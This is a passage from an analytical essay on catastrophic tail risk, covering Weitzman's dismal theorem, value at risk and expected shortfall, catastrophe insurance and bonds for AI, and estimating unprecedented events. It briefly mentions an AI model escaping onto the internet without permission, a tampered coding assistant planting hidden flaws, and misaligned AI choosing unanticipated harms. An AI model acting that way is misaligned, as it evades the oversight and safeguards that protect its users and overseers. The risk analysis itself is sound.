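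It starts with two periods, the present and a future roughly 200 years away. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption, after subtracting the damage from climate change, is an uncertain amount C. Weitzman asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The answer depends on how poor the future turns out to be:

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here β is the discount applied to future welfare, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, as Weitzman suggested, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth.

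If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the answer is an ordinary finite number:

E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Terrible futures are possible under this curve, but their probability falls so quickly that they add little.

In practice, people have to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, n, and whatever they believed beforehand. The true spread could always be larger than the data suggest, and averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution. The two curves look almost the same in the middle, but the tail of the Student's t falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, with an exponent of n + k, where k is the strength of prior knowledge. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

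E[M] is infinite because, as consumption falls, the value of an extra unit eventually rises faster than the probability falls. With η = 2 and a tail exponent of 10, a drop from a hundredth of today's consumption to a thousandth cuts the probability density by a factor of 58 but makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. At the next tenfold drop, the density falls by a factor of only 18, while the value again rises a hundredfold. Each step therefore adds more to E[M] than the last, so the total is infinite. Weitzman proved the same result for a wide range of starting curves, any finite n, and any η above zero.

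Weitzman did not think people should give up everything for the future, so he got a finite answer by setting a floor on consumption below which society dies. He tied the floor to how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, roughly the usual value for an individual life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. In this version of the theorem, E[M] grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises, however much data there is. A computer simulation that never samples futures with 99% of consumption gone would miss this effect.

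Under the dismal theorem, the expected loss of consumption stays finite, because a society cannot lose more than everything it consumes. The theorem therefore does not prove that expected loss fails as a measure of catastrophic risk, though it is often taken to. Its heavy tail arises because the spread of outcomes is unknown and has to be estimated, and its infinite result comes from how losses are valued.

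### Do the assumptions hold?

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to the climate. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used earthquakes to distinguish two cases. Planners might prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If their building rules change a lot at first but eventually settle, the tail matters but ordinary analysis still works, which he called weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the rules never settle and no best policy exists. In the Pareto example, the mean shows weak tail dominance at an exponent of 1.1 and strong tail dominance at 1.0.

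Nordhaus argued that strong dominance requires both a heavy tail and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition was unrealistic. It would mean that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

He also looked for the tail the theorem requires in data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For ten-year declines of more than about 15%, he estimated a Pareto exponent of 4.2 and concluded that the tail was too thin to trigger the theorem at normal levels of risk aversion. But for declines of more than 70%, his estimate was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75 that he said was too small because the periods overlapped. The lower exponent suggests that the tail gets heavier among the largest declines, which matter most,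 and no country in the data lost close to 99% of its consumption. The evidence is therefore much less reassuring about unprecedented events than about wars and depressions.

A separate dispute concerned the climate numbers. Weitzman combined 22 studies and added the effect of gases released by warming itself, such as methane from permafrost. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper limits of separate studies exaggerates the tail, and used ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C. Phillips-Robins reports a later official range of 2°C to 5°C, with 90% confidence, but this range gives little information about the shape of the tail above 5°C.

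Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that an analyst could easily remove the infinity by capping the damage or changing the welfare formula. The result would then be a large finite number that depended on exactly where the analyst put the cap. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare formula in his own climate work.

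One of Weitzman's examples supports him here. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and society values its survival at 1,000 times annual consumption. With η = 2, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If it values survival at 100 times annual consumption instead, the figure falls to 33%. Both answers are finite, but a policymaker could hardly use a calculation whose result depends this much on a number nobody knows.

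In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the criticisms into three groups and found only one convincing. Some economists had objected that Weitzman valued only the first tiny transfer to the future. They argued that once the present generation has set aside a reasonable amount, future generations can no longer end up with nothing, so the best amount to set aside is less than everything. Millner replied that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty. If they can only reduce emissions, which doesn't guarantee future consumption, catastrophe remains possible.

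Millner worked out when the problem returns. Let the probability density of warming fall with exponent g, and let damage grow as warming to the power γ. The calculation gives a finite answer only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2, taken from a theoretical study of the climate, and γ = 2, taken from Nordhaus's own work, η has to be below 1.5, so Weitzman's value of 2 is too high. Millner also did not find the criticisms of the heavy tail itself convincing.

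Of the criticisms, he accepted the one about welfare. Other reasonable welfare formulas give finite answers even with heavy tails, and some make the result fairly insensitive to the tail. Choosing between them means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole, which is an ethical question, and a harder one for extinction. Adding up individual preferences may not settle it. Millner showed that society's total welfare can be infinitely negative even when each person's welfare is finite, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum.

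Nordhaus and Millner have the stronger argument about infinity, but Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds. Nordhaus came fairly close to this position himself in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), where he concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### Could jumps in AI capability produce a heavy tail?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other threats to which his theorem might apply. He was less worried about asteroids, because the probability of a collision is small and, thanks to data on orbits and past collisions, almost known. AI has no comparable record, so for now any claim about the tail of its loss distribution has to rest on theory.

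Perrier (2025) offers one such theory in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. It is based on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how smooth changes cause sudden jumps. One number describes the state of an AI system, for example how misaligned it is. A second number, the control parameter, varies at random and might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. The system stays close to a safe state and causes no loss while the control parameter is below a critical value. If the parameter exceeds that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, like a ball rolling out of a bowl whose side has been lowered.

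In the main version, loss grows as a power q of how far the parameter overshoots the critical value:

P(loss > y) = P(overshoot > c × y^(1/q))

where c is a constant. The tail of the losses therefore depends on the tail of the overshoot. If q is 2 and the overshoot has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2.2, the losses have an exponent of 1.1, as in the accident example.

The conclusion depends largely on the assumptions. If the overshoot follows a bell curve and q is 1, losses have a thin tail however sudden the jump is. Perrier also assumes at one point in the proof that harm grows without limit as the parameter approaches the critical value from above, and at another that harm grows as the parameter moves further past it. These assumptions describe quite different systems and lead to different tails. A jump in capability is a reason to expect sudden harm, but it is not enough to make the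 harm heavy-tailed.

Perrier presents no data, mentions a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk", and leaves open what the control parameter is. The idea's main practical attraction is that, if researchers could find such a parameter, keeping it well below the critical value would directly limit the tail. To test the idea, they would have to measure how the parameter varies and collect loss data from incidents on both sides of the threshold. Even 100 incidents with known losses would leave a standard error of about 0.1 on an exponent near 1, too large to tell whether the mean is finite.

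## Measures of the worst outcomes and how insurers use them

One bad year can bankrupt an insurer whose average year is profitable. Insurers and their regulators therefore also use measures that describe only the tail of the loss distribution, mainly value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES).

### Value at risk and return periods

For a confidence level α, such as 99%, a firm's VaR is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing x or less is at least α. For a Pareto loss with minimum m and exponent a, the formula is

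VaR = m × (1 − α)^(−1/a)

The accidents in the previous section had a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.1, so their 99% VaR is about $66 million.

Insurers often express the same idea as a return period, which is one divided by the annual probability of a loss at least that large. If exactly one accident happens each year, $66 million is the one-in-100-year loss. If ten happen each year, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them costs at least that much, so such a loss should occur about once a decade. A one-in-200-year loss has about a 5% chance of happening in any given decade and an 18% chance during a 40-year career, though it is easy to misread the return period as a timetable.

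VaR does not reflect the size of losses past the cut-off. Activity B, which kills 10 million people once in a million years, has a VaR of zero deaths at every confidence level up to 99.9999%. Activity A, which kills ten people every year, has a VaR of ten. Anyone ranking the two by 99% VaR would conclude that only A was dangerous. A firm can exploit this. A firm whose only business was a guarantee with a 0.5% annual chance of costing it $1 billion would report a 99% VaR of zero, and it would report the same figure if the guarantee could cost $100 billion.

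### Expected shortfall

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath raised a different objection to VaR in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They set out four conditions for a sensible risk measure, one of which VaR can violate. This condition is that the risk of two portfolios combined should never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

Suppose two independent loans each have a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one fails is 1.8%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of $100 million. A bank that relied on VaR would conclude that holding both loans created $100 million of risk, and could cut its measured risk to zero by moving one into a subsidiary.

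ES, the average loss in the worst cases, meets all four conditions. It equals the average of VaR over every level from α to 1. For each loan, the worst 1% of cases is made up of the 0.9% of all cases in which the bank loses $100 million and another 0.1% in which it loses nothing, so the 99% ES is $90 million. For the pair, it is about $101 million, well below the $180 million total for the two loans measured separately.

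Some authors use a shorter definition. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems before deployment, defines ES as the average loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions such as the Pareto, but they can differ greatly for rare catastrophes. B's 99% VaR is zero, and every year has at least zero deaths, so the shorter definition averages over all years. It gives ten deaths, which is the expected loss, while the full definition gives 1,000.

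Rockafellar and Uryasev made ES practical to use in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), which showed that

ES = the minimum over c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α)

Here c can be read as a reserve, and the second term is the average overrun beyond it, scaled up. The c that gives the minimum is the VaR. For the Pareto accidents, c is $66 million and the average overrun across all accidents is $6.6 million. Dividing the overrun by 0.01 gives $658 million, and adding the reserve gives an ES of $724 million. With this formula, firms could use standard software and a set of simulated outcomes to search for the portfolio with the lowest ES.

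The Basel Committee later replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES in its rules for banks' trading losses. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures give almost the same figure. For the Pareto accidents, 99% VaR is $66 million and 97.5% ES is about $315 million.

ES is used because it is sensitive to the tail, but that also makes it only as accurate as the estimate of the tail. For a Pareto loss with exponent a, ES equals VaR divided by 1 − 1/a, which makes ES grow very quickly as a approaches 1.

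| Exponent | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $35 million | $150 million |
| 1.2 | $46 million | $279 million |
| 1.1 | $66 million | $724 million |
| 1.0 | $100 million | infinite |

With a record of 100 accidents, an analyst could easily mistake an exponent of 1.1 for 1.3. VaR would then be wrong by a factor of two and ES by a factor of five.

ES also misses any catastrophe that the analyst left out. If losses are never negative, the 99% ES is at most 100 times the expected loss, because the worst 1% of cases cannot contribute more than the total expected loss. B reaches this limit because all its deaths fall in the worst 1% of years, but its ES is still only 1,000 deaths, compared with the 10 million people it would kill.

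### From a storm to an exceedance curve

Insurers have the most experience estimating tails for natural disasters. They use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible storms or earthquakes, because a century of records contains too few large ones. Each event in the simulated catalogue has an annual probability. For each event, the model calculates the hazard at every insured address, such as the wind speed, and uses a damage curve to convert it into a repair cost for that type of building. It then applies each policy's terms and adds up what the insurer would pay.

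In an invented example, an insurer covers 10,000 houses on one coast. Each policyholder pays the first $5,000 of any damage, and the insurer pays the rest up to $100,000. At most one storm strikes each year.

| Storm | Annual chance | Houses hit | Damage per house | Total damage | Insurer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 5,000 | $6,000 | $30 million | $5 million |
| Severe | 2% | 8,000 | $30,000 | $240 million | $200 million |
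| Extreme | 0.25% | 10,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

The insurer's exceedance curve therefore shows a 0.25% chance of owing at least $1 billion, a 2.25% chance of at least $200 million and a 12.25% chance of at least $5 million. Its average loss is $7 million a year. The modelling company Verisk estimates that insured losses worldwide average $171 billion a year across all the perils it covers, up $19 billion from its previous estimate (Howard, 2026, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*).

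European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss, which is a 99.5% VaR over one year. For the coastal insurer, that is $200 million. The extreme storm would cost five times as much, but it comes only once in 400 years, so it doesn't affect the requirement and wouldn't even if it cost $10 billion. If better science raised the estimate of its probability from 0.25% to just over 0.5%, the required capital would jump to $1 billion.

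The standard also applies to each insurer separately. If 100 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, they average one failure every two years. If their risks are independent, failures usually come one at a time and the surviving insurers can take over the customers. If they all insure the same coast, there may be no failures for two centuries and then 100 at once. Both cases meet the standard equally well, though they differ in the same way as activities A and B.

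The curve omits any event missing from the catalogue. Physics can help modellers fill the catalogue for storms, but it is much less help with deliberate harm. Naik (2026), in *Wall Street Is Gaining Access to New Catastrophe Models*, reported that natural-catastrophe modellers were adapting their methods to war. An attacker, unlike a hurricane, might choose a target because its defences are weak. The frequency of attacks therefore depends on the defences, and past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

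### When nobody can defend a distribution

Analysts have no long record of AI catastrophes and no physical model for simulating them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from something similar. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, an analyst could start with data on conventional robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The analyst would have to choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail by judgement, then revise them as data came in.

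These choices largely determine the resulting ES. Suppose ordinary losses never reach $10 million, and one case in 1,000 is an extreme failure that costs at least that much. With an exponent of 1.1, the extreme failures contribute $11 million to the 99% ES, and with 1.3 they contribute $4.3 million. Neither figure would be based on data. Perrier's approach is useful for seeing how much an assumption matters, but treating the resulting ES as a measurement would be a mistake.

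Srivastava would not report a tail figure in such a case. Under *R-BED*, an organisation calculates VaR or ES only if it can defend the loss distribution. Otherwise it describes a severe but plausible scenario that includes the failure of shared components, lists the assumptions and works out the loss, without giving a probability. It then asks whether it could withstand that loss. It must do this even if its expected loss is low. Srivastava has not tested whether the framework improves decisions.

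*R-BED* also uses upper bounds. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If their failures are independent, both fail together 2% of the time. If nobody has shown that they are independent, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, so the organisation should plan for 10%.

The reinsurance company Gen Re applied similar reasoning to cyber insurance in August 2026. Its example is an invented insurer with 10,000 business customers, who together pay $150 million a year in premiums. Each policy pays out at most $2 million. The insurer can estimate from its own records that a normal year will bring 200 claims averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total.

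Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its AI model so that it inserts a hidden flaw into their software. No insurer has ever recorded such an event, so Gen Re gives it no probability. But the insurer knows it could owe at most 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. If it rewrites its policies to pay at most $100,000 each for such events, the maximum falls to $400 million, about 267% of a year's premiums. If it has no idea which customers share a supplier, it can assume that all 10,000 do, and the maximum with the $100,000 limit is then $1 billion.

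These ceilings hold whatever the probability turns out to be, unlike an ES based on a guessed exponent. But a ceiling doesn't help in deciding how much to spend on prevention, because it is the same for an event expected next year and one expected in a million years.

### Whose loss is counted

Gen Re's ceiling limits only the insurer's loss. If the tampering cost each of the 4,000 customers $2 million, the total damage would be $8 billion under either version of the policy. Under the rewritten version, the insurer would pay $400 million and the customers would bear the other $7.6 billion. The insurer would have cut its worst case by 95% without preventing any harm. *R-BED* does not allow an organisation to record a transfer of risk as a reduction in harm.

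The same thing happens on the imaginary coast. If the insurer holds exactly the required $200 million, it can pay only that much of the $1 billion it owes after the extreme storm. The homeowners bear the remaining $1.3 billion of the $1.5 billion in damage.

Insurers are now limiting their exposure to AI in much the same way. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 US insurers filed that year to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI policies insure each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover.

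Limited liability caps developers' losses too. Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its product causes $1 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the probability would save society $500 million a year but the company at most $5 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

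Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that insurance can partly correct the problem, because an insurer with money at stake has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. It can also make matters worse, since a company with insurance has less to lose, and the prospect of a government bailout has the same effect. Trout recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

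How much this would help depends on the amount of cover. If the company in the example had to buy $50 billion of it, the expected loss to the company and its insurer together would be $60 million a year. Halving the probability would save them $30 million, so the $100 million safeguard would still look like a bad investment.

Even a full count of direct damage can leave out most of the loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Insurers could add to the slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when construction projects stopped and airlines stopped flying. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect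 could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

### Asking underwriters about imagined disasters

Insurers' reluctance to cover terrorism led the US government to set up a programme that shares the largest losses with them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying the programme's annual scenario exercise for AI. Each year the US Treasury writes a detailed scenario of a hypothetical attack and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

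The Treasury's exercise produces a stressed loss but not a point on an exceedance curve, because insurers estimate the size of the loss but not its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating both. One group would write a scenario about an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would multiply the two numbers, add the result to its running total of expected losses, publish everything and start again with a new scenario.

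An analyst who doesn't do this will underestimate the expected annual loss by (1 − π)λξ on average, where λ is a scenario's annual frequency, ξ is its average cost and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. For example, if a $240 billion disaster happens once in 1,000 years and the analyst has a one-in-four chance of thinking of it, the estimate is too low by an average of $180 million a year.

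Carpenter and his co-authors keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. They think this would calm exaggerated fears about AI as well as reveal neglected dangers. But their argument depends on the underwriters' errors about frequency getting smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems more likely, because there is least evidence about the largest disasters. An underwriter who gives a global catastrophe a probability near zero may be showing good judgement or just a lack of imagination, and no claims will come in to show which.

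*Dark Speculation* acknowledges several other weaknesses. Its mathematics treats disasters as independent, although one attack often leads to others. Scenario writers may keep returning to familiar dangers, and criminals could learn from what they publish. A misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that nobody had written about, so *Dark Speculation* suggests keeping some scenarios secret. The calculations also compare estimates by mean and variance, but a Pareto loss with an exponent of 1.1 has infinite variance.

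There is also the practical objection that the Treasury's scenarios are confined to particular places, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage, since a blackout costs the same whether or not AI caused it. They add that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. This seems a good reason to try the exercise. Even if the probability estimates are poor, the scenarios may help identify defences worth building.

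### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors, rather than underwriters, set the price of a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage and the investors would lose that amount. Developers with better safety ratings would pay lower interest.

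The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year, equivalent to one disaster that wipes out the whole fund every 50 years on average. Investors in unfamiliar risks want much more than their expected loss, so the proposal adds four to six times that amount, for an interest rate of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

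The 2% is a guess, and the market would not necessarily correct it. A 12% interest rate could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want a large premium for uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 6% and want a small one. According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds could be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors disliked the terms. Investors would have good reason to be wary, because a major AI disaster would probably also cause technology shares to crash. Hurricanes rarely cause such crashes, which is partly why hurricane bonds are attractive.

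Defining the disaster that triggers payment is another problem. If payment depends on a court ruling, victims could wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow faster payment, but it might not match the actual harm. Paying out when losses across the industry pass a set total would avoid arguments about blame, but careful developers would share the cost of harm caused by careless ones.

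The bonds would also reveal very little about the far tail. Investors can lose only what they put in, so a $1 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster would cost them the same, and they have no reason to work out which is more likely. A $500 million fund would cover 0.5% of a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage. CSIS and Trout et al. both expect that governments would have to back private cover for losses on that scale. Taxpayers would then bear the part of the risk that insurers and investors had declined to price, and the government would need its own estimate of that risk.

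## Estimating events that have never happened

A government that backs private insurance against AI catastrophes cannot estimate their frequency from past cases, because there are none. People who study nuclear war or human extinction have the same problem. They have to learn what they can from near misses and years without a catastrophe. AI developers can also test their systems, but it is hard to estimate the probability of a disaster from test results.

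### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Take the natural logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

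p ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability at about 3/n. For example, if 1,500 people take a drug and nobody has a serious reaction, the upper bound on the reaction rate is about 3 in 1,500, or one in 500.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we treat those roughly 80 years as 80 trials, the upper bound on the annual probability of such use is about 3.7%. That is not very reassuring, since at 3.7% a year the chance of at least one such use in the next century would be 98%. Lowering the bound to one in a million a year, the frequency of activity B, would take about three million years without nuclear use.

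The probability that the true figure is below 3.7% depends partly on what the analyst believed beforehand, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. An analyst who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would now estimate the yearly probability at 1/(n + 2), or 1.2%. One who began by thinking nuclear war very unlikely would arrive at a much lower estimate, and the record could do little to settle their disagreement. An 80-year record would contain no nuclear war 45% of the time if the yearly probability were 1%, and 92% of the time if it were 0.1%. The evidence therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the higher figure implies ten times as many wars.

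### Testing for very high reliability

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system and 340 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

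Littlewood and Strigini had looked for a way around this problem in an earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered extrapolating from the rate at which failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, calculating a system's reliability from its structure, and relying on evidence of good engineering practice. They found that each method had limits and that combining them would help but not enough, and concluded that no solution existed at the time for systems that depend on complex software.

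AI developers can run far more trials than most engineers because millions of people use their products. But the rule of three assumes the trials are alike. If an AI system completes three million tasks without causing a catastrophe, the bound of one catastrophe per million tasks applies only to that system doing tasks of that kind. Its successor may have new abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network. The old system may have caused no catastrophe only because it was incapable of causing one, in which case its record is no evidence of how the new system will use its abilities.

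People also tend to give a system more access and harder work once it has a good record, which changes the trials again. Three million runs of one AI model are not fully independent either. If the model has a flaw that appears only in situations the tasks never included, every copy has it, and another three million runs of the same tasks would not reveal it.

### Learning from near misses

A major accident usually requires several things to go wrong together, and some of them go wrong fairly often. Precursor analysis uses these partial failures to estimate how close a plant came to an accident. In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study such events. The NRC started a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and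 Management* (2004).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Nuclear plants must report certain failures and shutdowns. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as minor, and analysts enter each of the rest into a risk model of the plant that reported it. They set whatever failed to "failed" in the model, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core.

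In an invented case, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The second generator starts and nothing bad happens. The analyst knows that such generators fail to start one time in 50, and that operators would fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten. The conditional probability of core damage is

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

The two ones stand for the storm and the repair, which both happened. A real event at the Catawba plant in 1996 got the same score. A transformer shorted out in a storm, and part of the plant's safety equipment had no power for nearly two and a half hours because a circuit breaker failed to close.

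When a safeguard is broken for months but never needed, the analyst calculates the extra risk over that period. If a broken generator raises the chance of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to five in 100,000, and stays broken for three months, the increase is 0.00004 × 0.25, or one in 100,000. For most events, the NRC's threshold for a precursor is a score of one in a million. It calls a precursor significant at one in 1,000.

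The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a fairly typical year. Plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 needed analysis and nine turned out to describe precursors. Inspectors found one more precursor that no plant had reported in this way. Near misses can also have a heavy tail: of the 74 precursors in the decade from 2015, two, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

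A rough calculation shows how much the method adds to a clean record. Since June 1985 the United States has run about 100 reactors without core damage, or roughly 3,900 reactor-years up to mid-2024. From that record alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one accident in 1,300 reactor-years. Over the same period the NRC lists seven significant precursors, with scores between one in 1,000 (Turkey Point, 1986) and one in 100 (Davis-Besse, 1985). The scores add up to 0.031 expected accidents, or one in about 125,000 reactor-years. This estimate is about 100 times lower than the upper bound, but it leaves out smaller precursors and accidents that start without warning, so the total risk should be higher.

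The extra precision depends on the accuracy of the risk models and of the data on how often pumps and generators fail. Most of the NRC's plant models do not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. The programme does not review security incidents, which would be a serious gap in any version for AI because many of the feared scenarios involve deliberate attacks.

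The results can also be badly wrong when nobody has measured the steps. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of the probability of existential catastrophes and similar disasters. Some of the researchers they cite estimated the chance that laboratory work on dangerous flu strains would start a pandemic by multiplying together the probability that a worker gets infected and the probability that containment then fails. Two of the teams used the same formula and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

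A precursor programme for AI seems worth having anyway, since developers would at least have to write down which safeguards had worked and which had not. An obvious first case would be an AI model getting onto the internet without permission, as one did at OpenAI in 2026. The conditional probability of a catastrophe, given such an incident, would be hard to estimate. Nuclear analysts have a well-defined end point, core damage, and decades of data on the equipment that prevents it. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI company's monitoring, or an agreed list of the steps between an escape and a catastrophe.

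### What survivors can infer

Human extinction raises a further problem because no one would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the kinds of disaster that are missing from our records because we could not have survived them.

To restate Ćirković and colleagues' numerical example, suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in the next million years, and the inhabitants survive an eruption only 10% of the time. Then 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants of 50 others survive one. Historians on the 550 planets that are still inhabited will find a past eruption on 50 of them, or 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. If no one ever survived an eruption, historians would find none in the record,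 however likely eruptions were, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such records deserve no confidence at all.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence about the risk. Historians on very dangerous planets would be misled, but there would be very few of them. Suppose a planet's inhabitants have survived for 11 periods of a million years each and find one eruption in their past. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or one in 11, the rate they observe.

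| | If the chance is 50% | If it is 1 in 11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 50%, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

The argument for a correction uses the second row and neglects the first. When the inhabitants take both into account, they should trust the rate they observe. The algebra is short. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

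p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor does not contain p, so it cancels when the inhabitants compare two values of p. This leaves the formula for estimating a coin's bias from n tosses.

Thomas explains the intuition with a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence that the diet is healthy. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked the ten when they were young and all of them had reached 100. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat our survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. We know the same facts about Earth as she does, so it is hard to see why we should draw a different conclusion.

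I find no flaw in the algebra, but the reply does depend on a contested philosophical choice.

Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances without first asking how likely they were to be this observer rather than another. Philosophers who start from that question can get different answers when the number of observers depends on the event. Survivors do face a bias in a narrower sense. The rule of three is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time, but if eruptions are always fatal and very common, everyone left to apply it will get a bound that is too low. The 5% limit holds only if we also count the planets where nobody survived to apply the rule.

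Our species has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 67,000 on the annual probability of human extinction from such hazards. That bound does not cover advanced AI, which did not exist for nearly all of those years.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

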